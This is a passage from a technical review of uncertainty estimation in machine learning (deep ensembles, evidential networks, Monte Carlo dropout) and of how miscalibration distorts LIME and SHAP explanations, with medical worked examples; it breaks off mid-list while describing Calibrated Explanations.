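The networks in a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the seeds determine things like the starting weights and the order of the training cases. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions.

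Suppose five networks predict the risk of a patient, C:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 20% | 10% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.448 |

The variance of the five predictions is 0.0029, a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The entropy formula gives a total uncertainty of H(0.10) = 0.469 bits, of which 0.448 bits are aleatoric and 0.021 bits, or about 5%, are epistemic. But five networks are a small sample, and removing network 5 would reduce the variance from 0.0029 to 0.0005.

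The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. This is probably because averaging moderates extreme predictions, which helps most when the networks are overconfident.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the need to train several networks. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting, and developers normally stop using it when training ends. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same patient's data through the network many times, and treat the results like an ensemble's predictions. *CLEAR* (2025) describes Monte Carlo dropout as another ensemble method. DropConnect is a variant that switches off connections between units instead of whole units.

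### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single run. For each class *k*, it produces a non-negative number eₖ, called the evidence for that class. In the standard version, the values αₖ = eₖ + 1 are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. If S is the sum of the α values, the predicted probability of class *k* is αₖ/S. With K classes, a common summary of the uncertainty is u = K/S.

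For a yes-or-no outcome, patient A's distribution, Beta(2,18), comes from evidence of 1 for and 17 against, with u = 2/20 = 0.1. Patient B's, Beta(200,1800), comes from evidence of 199 for and 1,799 against, with u = 0.001. With no evidence, the distribution is flat, the predicted risk is 50% and u is 1.

The network's outputs look like counts of patients, but they are learned from single outcomes rather than counted. Bengs and colleagues proved that single outcomes are not enough to determine the right spread.

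### Testing without the true probability

Benchmark datasets rarely include the true probability for each case, so researchers test second-order uncertainty indirectly. They check whether it is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, higher for unfamiliar inputs, or useful for choosing which cases to label next.

Scores on these tests usually depend only on how a method ranks the cases by epistemic uncertainty. Multiplying every epistemic variance by 100 would change neither the ranking nor the score. A method can therefore score very well even if the range it gives for each case is ten times too wide.

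### Does the uncertainty shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) trained evidential networks on datasets of increasing size. The networks became more accurate, but their average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

Shen and colleagues also explained why. Let λ be the weight of the training penalty for departing from a flat distribution. For several widely used versions and a yes-or-no outcome with true probability *p*, they proved that the ideal output is

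Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1−p)/λ).

This formula does not include the size of the dataset. If *p* is 10% and λ is 0.01, the network should output Beta(11,91), which has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. If λ is 0.001, it should output Beta(101,901), with a standard deviation of 0.95 points. More data bring the network closer to this target, but the developer's choice of λ determines the spread. In the experiments, the aleatoric uncertainty also changed with λ, although it is supposed to be a property of the data.

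Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs that Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman published in 2022, but agreed with their conclusion that the uncertainty does not vanish.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the second-order uncertainty reported by evidential networks with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when it is trained on fresh data. They simulated a yes-or-no outcome whose probability varied between 50% and 90% depending on a single input, drew 100 training sets, and trained an ordinary network on each. They then compared the range of these networks' predictions with the evidential networks' 95% intervals.

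The intervals did not match the reference. One type of evidential network gave intervals of almost zero width without a penalty, and adding one made them wider but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Another type gave very different answers when the researchers retrained it on the same data from new starting weights. The penalty acts like a fixed budget of uncertainty for the whole training set, with its size set by the penalty's weight. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that the numbers can be used to rank cases by uncertainty, but not to measure how uncertain each case is.

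### The defence of evidential learning

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that the uncertainty an evidential network reports doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data. They argue that it represents "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the class probabilities when the network's weights are fixed. An evidential network leaves out uncertainty about the weights because it uses only one set of them.

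They show that *u* closely follows mutual information and variance, two established measures of this spread. This is weak evidence, because all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S. The agreement shows that *u* summarises the reported distribution well, but not that the distribution is right.

*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates how relevant search results are from users' clicks, defends evidential learning as a heuristic while accepting that the shape of its distributions may be wrong. It uses a penalty that favours spread and stops training early to keep the distribution from collapsing to a single point.

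Other work tries to repair the method. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that the training signal vanishes for cases to which the network assigns no evidence, so the network cannot learn from the cases where it most needs to. Shen and colleagues propose a bigger change, in which they train many ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their experiments, this fixed the problem with epistemic uncertainty and gave some of the best results on unfamiliar inputs. Predictions still take only one run, but the developer must train all the other networks first.

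### Does the uncertainty grow on unfamiliar inputs?

The uncertainty could still flag inputs unlike the training data even if its scale is arbitrary. Shen and colleagues think this explains the success of evidential networks. The total S tends to be larger for inputs that resemble the training data than for others, much like the score in an existing method for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Results depend on the dataset and on which methods are compared. Liu and colleagues trained their evidential model on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its uncertainty could separate those images from photographs of house numbers. It scored 92.6 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for the best earlier evidential method. The score varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 6.0), and the comparison did not include deep ensembles.

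*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with the same basic network for every method. The unfamiliar inputs were close-up textures and pictures of plants and animals. Deep ensembles and some methods based on credal sets clearly did better than a single ordinary network, while the two evidential methods were among the worst. The benchmark did not include Liu and colleagues' newer version, which might do better.

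Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on 13 tasks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The ranking of methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of the tasks, which is a good reason not to rely on CIFAR-10 alone.

The best detector in the ImageNet experiments was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input is from the training data in the network's internal representation. It had an advantage because its developers could tune it on the same kind of blurred and distorted photographs, at the same severity, as those in the test. The advantage disappeared when the distortion was slightly stronger. A hospital can't tune a detector this way unless it already knows how future patients will differ from those in its training data.

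Second-order methods help less with detecting errors. In selective prediction, a model makes no prediction on the most uncertain cases, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. Hofman and colleagues found that a single ordinary network was hard to beat and that the evidential methods did worse. Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential networks were unusually good at distinguishing their correct predictions from their mistakes, but were less accurate overall. Their advantage in detecting mistakes disappeared among networks of similar accuracy.

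### Are the aleatoric and epistemic numbers distinct?

A doctor might order more tests when epistemic uncertainty is high and accept the risk when the uncertainty is aleatoric. This only works if the estimates of the two uncertainties can differ. Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy formula to calculate both estimates for 12 methods that produce second-order distributions. They measured the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the cases have the same order under both estimates and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

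On ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10, they were at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, so the models have less to learn from. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Arithmetic may account for some of the rest. Take a patient, D, for whom each of the five networks gives ten times the odds it gave for C:

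| | Patient C | Patient D |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5%, 6%, 8%, 11%, 20% | 34%, 39%, 47%, 55%, 71% |
| Average | 10% | 49% |
| Aleatoric entropy (bits) | 0.448 | 0.949 |
| Epistemic entropy (bits) | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| Variance of the predictions | 0.0029 | 0.0172 |

The networks' log-odds differ by the same amount for both patients. Yet patient D has more than twice the epistemic entropy and six times the variance, because the same difference in log-odds produces a larger difference in probability near 50% than near 0%. Aleatoric uncertainty is also highest near 50%, so epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rise together.

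Mucsányi and colleagues got much more distinct estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty by using the Mahalanobis distance for the first and the entropy of an ordinary network for the second. The two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The distance was unrelated to how much human labellers disagreed about a photograph, as a purely epistemic measure should be. No method measured aleatoric uncertainty very well, and almost all had a correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the labellers' disagreement.

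One limitation of this benchmark is that its networks had finished training on large datasets, so they may have had little epistemic uncertainty left to measure. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a medical study of pulse signals from optical sensors, nevertheless repeats the warning, advising caution in using the separate uncertainty estimates to choose training data, select models or diagnose problems. *CLEAR* cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo in which ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, but deep ensembles were also among the methods with high correlations in this later benchmark.

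Active learning tests the distinction in practice. A model starts with a few labelled cases and repeatedly chooses more for people to label. In theory it should choose the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, since that is the part of its uncertainty that more data can reduce. Hofman and colleagues tested this on two tabular datasets, starting with 1,000 labelled cases and adding 1,000 in each of ten rounds. Choosing cases by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Most methods did worse than an ordinary network that received randomly chosen cases, and none did better than an ordinary network that chose the cases where its two most likely classes were closest in probability.

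Hofman and colleagues suggest that labels near the boundary between classes are especially informative, even when the outcomes there are partly random. They also note that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea itself. Ensembles did better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, but mostly because they were already better predictors.

### Experiments on epistemic calibration

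*Can we trust our models?* tests second-order distributions with its own error measure instead of a ranking. Epistemic calibration requires only that the average of each reported distribution match the observed frequency.

In an experiment on artificial data from two overlapping groups, a random forest's epistemic calibration error fell from 0.07 with 10 training cases to 0.007 with more than 50, and then levelled off. With very fine bins, these values would correspond to typical gaps of about 26 and 8 percentage points between observed frequency and average prediction. The drop shows that the forest's average predictions became more accurate, but not that the disagreement among its trees came to match the true uncertainty.

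The second experiment used ten yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10, such as "truck or not". To two decimal places, DropConnect had an error of 0.00 on every task, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles had 0.00 or 0.01, and the random forest had 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had a poor average only because of its 0.24 error on the truck task; its error on the other nine was 0.00.

Some of the random forest's error may come from the coarse bins, which complicates the comparison. The article groups cases by the predictions of all the individual models, and for a forest of 100 trees it uses only 100 bins to cover every combination. Suppose one tree predicts 30% and 50% for two cases in the same bin, and another predicts 50% and 30%. Both trees average 40% over the bin. If 40% of such cases have the outcome, the predictions are right on average, but the measured error is still 0.01 because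 the trees' predictions differ for each case. DropConnect's good score suggests only that its average predictions were well calibrated.

### Tests on medical data

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) surveys how medical researchers use these methods. Evidential networks are popular for images, including for grading prostate cancer and classifying eye scans. Researchers have applied Monte Carlo dropout to tissue slides and ensembles to ultrasound videos of the heart. The survey recommends Bayesian networks for uncertainty about individual pixels and deep ensembles for patient records, but finds that uncertainty estimates are still uncommon in clinical practice.

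According to the survey, evidential networks give meaningful uncertainty estimates. Given the results of Shen, Jürgens and their colleagues, this is plausible when the estimates are used to sort scans so that a doctor reviews the most uncertain ones first, but much less plausible when they are used to tell a patient that the risk is between 5% and 15%.

Hofman and colleagues tested conformal prediction sets with a target of 90% on two medical datasets, one of mouse bone images and one of MRI scans, in which several people had labelled each image. On the mouse bone images, the sets contained the correct label about 90% of the time. But a set is reliable for a particular image only if it covers at least 90% of the labellers' votes for that image. Depending on the method, this was true for only 74% to 79% of the mouse bone images and 72% to 81% of the MRI scans.

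Lechuga López and colleagues list use in a different hospital as a source of uncertainty. A new hospital may have different scanners, which changes the images. The closest substitute for this change in the benchmarks is distorted photographs. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods still distinguished correct predictions from wrong ones almost as well as before, even when distortion cut accuracy to below 25%. On CIFAR-10, this ability deteriorated along with accuracy. Medical datasets are often closer in size to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 result may be the better guide for medical imaging.

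Patients at a new hospital may also have different risks for reasons that their records don't show, as in the earlier example of a 10% prediction that should be 20% at a second hospital. Five networks trained at the first hospital would all predict about 10% for such a patient at either hospital, so their predictions would vary no more at the second than at the first. Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks would also give the same uncertainty at both hospitals, because their inputs would be the same. The second hospital could discover the error only by comparing the predictions with its own patients' outcomes.

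## Experiments on how miscalibration distorts explanations

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered patient records. These records can be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's probabilities for them may be far off, even if the model is well calibrated on real patients. Because LIME and SHAP calculate attributions from these probabilities, the errors distort the attributions.

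In the earlier example, a model predicts 10% for a patient given both age and smoking, 6% given only age, 5% given only smoking and 4% given neither. The Shapley values are 3.5 points for age and 2.5 for smoking. Suppose 5% is the real frequency among such smokers, but the model outputs 9% when the software blanks out their age. The Shapley values then become ½[(6 − 4) + (10 − 9)] = 1.5 points for age and ½[(9 − 4) + (10 − 6)] = 4.5 for smoking. Smoking now ranks above age, although the 10% prediction is as good as before.

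*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example with brain scans. An image classifier correctly found a tumour in a full scan and still found it when only some of the relevant regions were visible. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions instead, the prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. A perturbation method would count those irrelevant regions as evidence of a tumour.

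### How much a set of features is worth

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out how such errors affect a measure of global importance. Let *S* be the set of features left intact while the software perturbs all the others. The predictive power of *S* is the average log-loss with every feature perturbed, minus the average log-loss with *S* intact. They proved that

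predictive power of S = baseline bias + mutual information − calibration error.

Baseline bias is the extra log-loss from using the model's prediction with every feature perturbed instead of the overall frequency of the outcome. Mutual information is how much the model's output, with only *S* intact, reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Calibration error is the extra log-loss from using those outputs as they are instead of replacing each one with the observed frequency of the outcome among cases with the same output. It is the log-loss counterpart of the reliability term in the Brier score.

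Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a blood test splits them into two equal groups with risks of 20% and 80%. The table shows the test's predictive power for three models, in natural-log units.

| Prediction with everything perturbed | Prediction with only the test intact | Baseline bias | Mutual information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% or 80% | 0 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
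| 50% | 5% or 95% | 0 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 5% or 95% | 0.511 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.564 |

The test gives all three models the same information. In the second row, overconfidence makes the test look almost useless. In the third, the prediction with everything perturbed is so bad that the test is credited with correcting it and looks about three times as informative as it is.

The formula is exact if the fully perturbed input is the same for everyone, as when the software replaces each feature with its average. A blurred photograph still contains some information about the original, which the formula would also have to subtract.

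When a model is perfectly calibrated under every perturbation, predictive power equals mutual information. This is the information in the model's output, which can be less than the information in the features. For example, a model could predict the overall frequency whenever any feature is missing. It would be perfectly calibrated on perturbed inputs, but every incomplete set of features would have a predictive power of 0, and Shapley values would divide the importance equally among all the features.

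Calibration error doesn't always change the ranking of features. Adding a feature to a set raises the set's predictive power by the information gained minus the increase in calibration error. For the empty set, the calibration error is the baseline bias. If the error depended only on how many features were missing, it would shift every feature's Shapley value by the same amount. The ranking can change only if the error differs between sets of the same size.

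### The bound for a single patient

Decker and colleagues also give a theorem about individual explanations. Take the attributions for one input, compare them with those from a version of the model that is perfectly calibrated under all perturbations, and average the squared differences over the features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at most

2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)),

where *C* is the largest calibration error for any set of intact features.

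At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9. But a Shapley value of a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two of them differ by at most 2, and the mean squared difference is at most 4. The bound therefore excludes no possible value, even when *C* is 0. It drops below 4 only at confidence levels under about 86%. A square root of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of 10 percentage points, would require a confidence level of about 0.001%.

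The square root comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random deviations, to a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4. The inequality is useful for averages of many draws, but here there is only one patient.

For Shapley values, the other term gives a usable limit on the squared error averaged over patients. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared gap between the model's probability and the calibrated one averages at most C/2 for each set of features. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two predictions, so its error is a weighted average of differences between two prediction errors. The square of each difference is at most twice the sum of the two squared errors, so the squared error of a Shapley value averages at most 2 × (C/2 + C/2) = 2C.

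If *C* is 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 14 points. If *C* is 0.26, the limit is 72 points, which is too loose to be very useful. A limit that holds for 95% of patients is looser for the same *C*. It limits the squared error to 40*C*, which allows errors of up to 63 points when *C* is 0.01.

The mathematics shows that miscalibration can badly distort an explanation, but experiments are needed to measure how much it distorts the explanation for a typical patient.

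### A temperature for each level of perturbation

To correct the errors, Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX. It is a version of temperature scaling that fits a separate temperature for each share of perturbed features:

1. Divide the possible shares, from 0% to 100%, into bins, for example ten of equal width.
2. For each bin, take labelled cases that the model did not train on, perturb random sets of features of the right size, and find the temperature with the lowest log-loss.
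3. When computing an explanation, apply to each perturbed input the temperature for its bin.

The experiments used 200 labelled cases with ten random perturbations each, giving 2,000 inputs per bin. Decker and colleagues report that a few hundred cases are enough to get most of the possible improvement, and that using more than ten bins adds little.

The table gives some of their results for the maximum calibration error as the share of perturbed features varies. They replaced features with averages in tabular data, and set pixels to zero or blurred them in ImageNet photographs.

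| Data and model | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX | Reduction by ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype, simple network | 0.080 | 0.112 | 0.006 | 92% |
| Electricity, residual network | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 58% |
| Credit, residual network | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 | 7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50, zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 | 97% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 | 97% |
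| ImageNet, vision transformer, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 80% |

In the article's main results, ReCalX lowered the maximum error in every comparison, by 7% to 92% on tabular data and by 80% to 97% on images. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on intact inputs, raised it in seven of the eight tabular comparisons and two of the eight image comparisons. This is probably because these networks were slightly underconfident on intact inputs and overconfident on perturbed ones, so a temperature that sharpened the intact predictions made the perturbed ones worse. A developer who recalibrates a model this way before explaining it may therefore make its explanations less reliable.

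A single temperature fitted on perturbed inputs would not be enough, because calibration error varies with how much of the input is perturbed. Across ten tabular datasets, the error tended to grow with the share of perturbed features, but ResNet50's error was largest when few pixels were missing.

These maxima are over shares of perturbed features, whereas the theorem's *C* is a maximum over individual sets. Suppose a model predicts risks that are too high when blood pressure is missing and too low when age is missing. The two errors can cancel when all inputs with one missing feature are pooled, so the error for the bin looks small. ReCalX uses one temperature for both kinds of input, so it can't correct errors in opposite directions.

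ReCalX also can do little to correct a badly skewed baseline. With a yes-or-no outcome, a temperature can move a prediction towards 50% but not past it. If 10% of patients have a disease and the model predicts 60% when every feature is missing, it can lower that prediction to 50% at best.

ReCalX also applies a temperature to intact inputs, since they fall into the lowest bin, so the attributions add up to the difference between two recalibrated predictions. If a doctor sees the explanation next to the model's original prediction of 10%, the contributions may not sum correctly.

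### What a temperature does to attributions

Even a correction that treats every input alike can change an explanation. In a hypothetical model, the log-odds for a disease start at −5. For one patient, age adds 2, a blood marker adds 3, and smoking adds 2.5 only in combination with the marker. With all three, the log-odds are 2.5, a risk of 92%. Temperature scaling then divides the log-odds of every prediction by 2, whether the input is intact or perturbed.

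| Shapley value | Log-odds, original | Log-odds, temperature 2 | Probability, original | Probability, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 4.25 | 2.125 | 50.8 points | 39.7 points |
| Age | 2.00 | 1.000 | 18.4 points | 16.4 points |
| Smoking | 1.25 | 0.625 | 22.5 points | 14.1 points |
| Total | 7.50 | 3.750 | 91.7 points | 70.1 points |

The temperature halves every attribution computed on log-odds but does not change their ranking. For attributions computed on probabilities, smoking ranks above age before the correction and below it afterwards. Smoking matters most when the marker has already brought the risk near 50%, where a step in log-odds changes the probability most. The higher temperature flattens that part of the curve and makes steps at the low end, where age counts on its own, change the probability more.

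ReCalX can also change the ranking on log-odds, because it gives different weights to inputs with different numbers of missing features. In this example, though, the ranking would change only if the temperature with two features missing were more than four times the temperature with one missing.

Whether an explanation uses probabilities or log-odds matters even without recalibration. Suppose either of two warning signs alone gives a risk of 99%, and both together give 99.99%. Removing one sign lowers the probability by only about 1 point, so the sign looks unimportant, but it halves the log-odds from 9.2 to 4.6. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested this on language models that output probabilities for a list of options in one step, by planting known rules in the input and checking whether SHAP recovered them. When either of two words was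 enough to trigger a decision, SHAP recovered the pair in 89% to 100% of cases using log-odds and in 57% to 82% using probabilities, depending on the model. When the rule required both words, the two scales worked about equally well.

That is a good reason for an engineer to use log-odds, but less clearly so for a doctor, because a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is as large on the log-odds scale as a rise from 10% to 53%.

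### Whether the explanations improved

Lower calibration error matters here only if it improves the explanations. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real model, so Decker and colleagues tested this indirectly. In one test, they ranked the features of each tabular dataset by average Shapley value, removed them in that order, and retrained the network after each removal. A larger rise in loss suggests that the ranking found features that matter. On the electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss.

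This is the best evidence in the article, because it depends only on the order of the features and not on the size of the attributions. However, the loss after each removal is averaged over only three training runs, and the retrained network can use the remaining features differently from the original. If two features carry the same information, the original network may rely heavily on one of them, yet removing it and retraining would barely increase the loss. The test therefore measures which features are useful in the data more than which ones the original network used. It is also only loosely connected to the theorem, which defines importance by loss, while the experiment averages attributions of predictions.

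*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), a shorter version of the work, compared explanations of 200 photographs with the regions that people consider important. ReCalX raised the rank correlation for Shapley values from 0.16 to 0.24 for one network, DenseNet, and by smaller amounts for two others. The share of positive attribution that fell inside a box around the labelled object rose by 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Neither measure depends on the overall size of the attributions. But agreement with people is desirable only when the network relies on the same parts of the image as people do. If a network identifies a boat by the water around it, a faithful explanation should highlight the water and would get a lower score.

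### Lower sensitivity or smaller attributions

Decker and colleagues also measured how robust the explanations were, using a metric called sensitivity, for which lower is better. They used 200 ImageNet photographs, four networks, two kinds of perturbation, and three methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. Average sensitivity fell in every comparison, by 3% to 23%, and maximum sensitivity fell by 0.1% to 42%.

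| Average sensitivity, pixels set to zero | LIME, original | LIME, ReCalX | Kernel SHAP, original | Kernel SHAP, ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| Vision transformer | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| SigLIP | 1.22 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.22 |

Part of this fall could reflect smaller attributions. In the blood marker example, a temperature of 2 reduced the total on the probability scale by 24%, about as much as the largest fall in average sensitivity. If a metric is just the difference between two sets of attributions, shrinking both lowers the score even when the explanation is as erratic as before. Dividing the difference by the size of the original attributions prevents this. The article's main text describes the metric only as how much explanations change under tiny changes to the input, which leaves open whether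 it includes this division.

If it does, two unrelated explanations of equal size would score √2, or about 1.41. Kernel SHAP's averages ranged from 1.40 to 1.71 before the correction and from 1.13 to 1.66 after it, so a barely altered photograph would still often get an almost unrelated explanation. Some of the difference between explanations may come from the random sampling in LIME and Kernel SHAP rather than the change to the photograph. Feature ablation, which involves no sampling, had lower scores in nearly every case.

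The feature ablation results need some caution too. For two of the four networks, the uncorrected average and maximum are identical to three decimals whether the researchers set pixels to zero or blurred them, which suggests a copying error.

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* recommends a robustness measure that lies between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable across methods, datasets and models. A measure that compares only the ranking of features before and after the change would also show whether ReCalX makes explanations steadier or just smaller.

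### Matching the model instead of the outcomes

The closest follow-up in 2026, by Sridhar and colleagues, tests a different correction for a related problem, so it isn't a replication. The problem, which they call missingness bias, is that removing features systematically pushes predictions towards one class, as with the brain scan that became "healthy". They measure this bias by comparing how often the model picks each class on perturbed inputs and on intact ones.

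Their correction, MCal, multiplies the model's logits by a fitted matrix and adds fitted constants. Its recommended version, like ReCalX, is fitted separately for each share of missing features. Unlike temperature scaling, MCal can change which class is most likely, so it could move a skewed 60% below 50%. It needs no outcome data because it is fitted to the class the model picked for the intact input. Fitting takes a few seconds.

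MCal's target penalises some changes in prediction that should happen, although the model's own predictions may seem a natural target for explaining it. For example, if the software removes the one feature that pointed to a tumour, the prediction should change. The measure of missingness bias has a similar flaw. If a disease affects 10% of patients, a calibrated model with every feature missing predicts 10% for everyone and so never picks "disease". On intact records it picks "disease" for some patients. The measure counts this difference as bias, even though the model is behaving correctly.

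Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tables. MCal reduced missingness bias more than temperature scaling or a simple form of Platt scaling did, and often more than retraining the model on perturbed inputs. The advantage over retraining seems to come from the separate fits, since a version with a single fit usually did worse than retraining.

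They measured the quality of LIME and SHAP explanations only on the brain scans. After MCal, the model's confidence fell less when it was given only the highest-ranked regions, which they count as a better explanation, and also when those regions were missing, which they count as robustness. However, MCal trains the model to keep its original answer whatever is missing, so both figures could improve without any change in the ranking of regions. Many researchers read a large fall after removing the top regions as a sign of a good explanation, and by that standard MCal made the explanations worse.

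In selected examples, LIME gave less weight to the borders of scans after the correction, and the word "hematuria" gained importance in an exam question about a drug that can cause it. Sridhar and colleagues say medical experts still need to validate such examples.

### Earlier experiments and clinical data

The idea that calibration helps explanations is older than these methods. In *Calibrating Healthcare AI*, Thiagarajan, Sattigeri and colleagues (2020) used 10,015 images of skin lesions covering seven diagnoses. They trained one network to score each diagnosis and another to put an interval around each score, adjusting the intervals until they contained the target score about 70% of the time. Their model was 74% accurate, compared with 68% for an ordinary network using the same features.

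To explain a diagnosis, the researchers searched for similar images that would make the model more or less certain. Some of these images showed that the model was responding to irrelevant corners of the photograph as well as to the lesion. This is useful to know, but the experiment doesn't show that calibration improved the explanations, because the researchers didn't produce the same kind of explanation for an uncalibrated network.

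Decker and colleagues cite three later studies as the first empirical evidence of a benefit from calibration: "Calibrate to interpret" by Scafarto and colleagues (2022), and "Investigating the impact of calibration on the quality of explanations" (2023) and "Calibrated explanations" (2024), both by Löfström and colleagues. Scafarto and colleagues proposed calibrating on intact inputs. The ReCalX results suggest that this does not reliably help, because ordinary temperature scaling often increased the error on the perturbed inputs that LIME and SHAP use.

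Evidence from clinical data is limited. The main ReCalX results come from four non-clinical tables and everyday photographs. Delaunay's tests included 300 synthetic descriptions of emergency patients. MCal has the widest medical coverage, but its measurements of explanation quality come from one set of brain scans.

Results on large benchmarks may not carry over to clinical risk models, which often have few cases with the outcome. ReCalX needed only 200 labelled cases per dataset in the experiments. If an outcome affects 10% of patients, about 20 of those 200 cases would have it, and perturbing each record ten times would not add any patients. The fitted temperature could therefore change noticeably with a different sample of 200 patients.

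## Experiments on explanations that report their own uncertainty

A doctor who reads "smoking: 2.5 points" next to a 10% risk may want to know how far off the 2.5 could be. Some of the uncertainty comes from the explanation software, which often relies on random sampling and can give a different figure on each run. Some comes from the model, because a model fitted to other patients would give different probabilities. The figure also depends on settings such as the background data, the patients whose values SHAP uses to fill in missing features.

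In the earlier example, the background was all patients, and the Shapley values were 3.5 points for age and 2.5 for smoking. Suppose the software instead fills in values from patients of the same age. Replacing the patient's age then changes nothing, so the prediction is 6% without the smoking status and 10% with it. Age gets 0 points and smoking gets 4. Both explanations are correct, but the first compares the patient with all patients and the second with patients of the same age. The intervals described below treat such choices as fixed, so they don't include this variation.

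### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

The original model is rarely exactly linear near the patient's record, and the part that LIME's linear model can't fit shifts the weights differently in each run. If the original model were exactly linear there, any large enough set of LIME's randomly altered copies of the record would give the same weights.

If LIME switches off each feature in half of the copies and counts all copies equally, the standard error of a weight is about 2σ/√n, where n is the number of copies and σ is the typical gap between the two models' predictions. If σ is 5 percentage points, 1,000 copies give a standard error of 0.32 points. LIME would then rank two features in the wrong order in about a third of runs if their weights with unlimited copies were 2.0 and 1.8 points.

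S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses statistical tests to set the number of copies. Before LIME selects each feature, S-LIME tests whether a fresh set of copies would probably change the choice. If so, it draws more copies. In the example, reducing the chance of a wrong order to 5% would take about 13,500 copies.

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) puts an interval around each weight. Its BayesLIME method replaces LIME's linear fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a distribution for each weight, and BayesSHAP does the same for the sampling version of SHAP. Users can also choose the interval's width and let the software estimate how many more copies it needs. Using the figures above, a 95% interval from 1,000 copies would extend about 0.6 points on each side. Narrowing it to 0.1 points on each side would take about 38,000 copies.

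A narrow interval of this kind means that more copies would hardly change the explanation, not that the model is right. If the model predicts 10% for patients whose risk is 20%, more copies give a more precise explanation of a wrong prediction.

These intervals can leave out much more variation than they include. In *Fast Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) explained random forest predictions on 31 datasets with numerical outcomes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When they reran LIME on the same model, the weight of the most important feature typically had a standard deviation of 0.003. When they refitted the model on newly drawn data, the standard deviation was typically 0.024. For SHAP, the figures were 0 and 0.010.

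### Calibrated Explanations

A method called Calibrated Explanations tries to capture uncertainty about the model's probabilities. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, use Venn–Abers, which turns each prediction into a low value p₀, a high value p₁ and a merged probability between them. The method handles one feature at a time:

1. Recalibrate the prediction for the patient's actual record.
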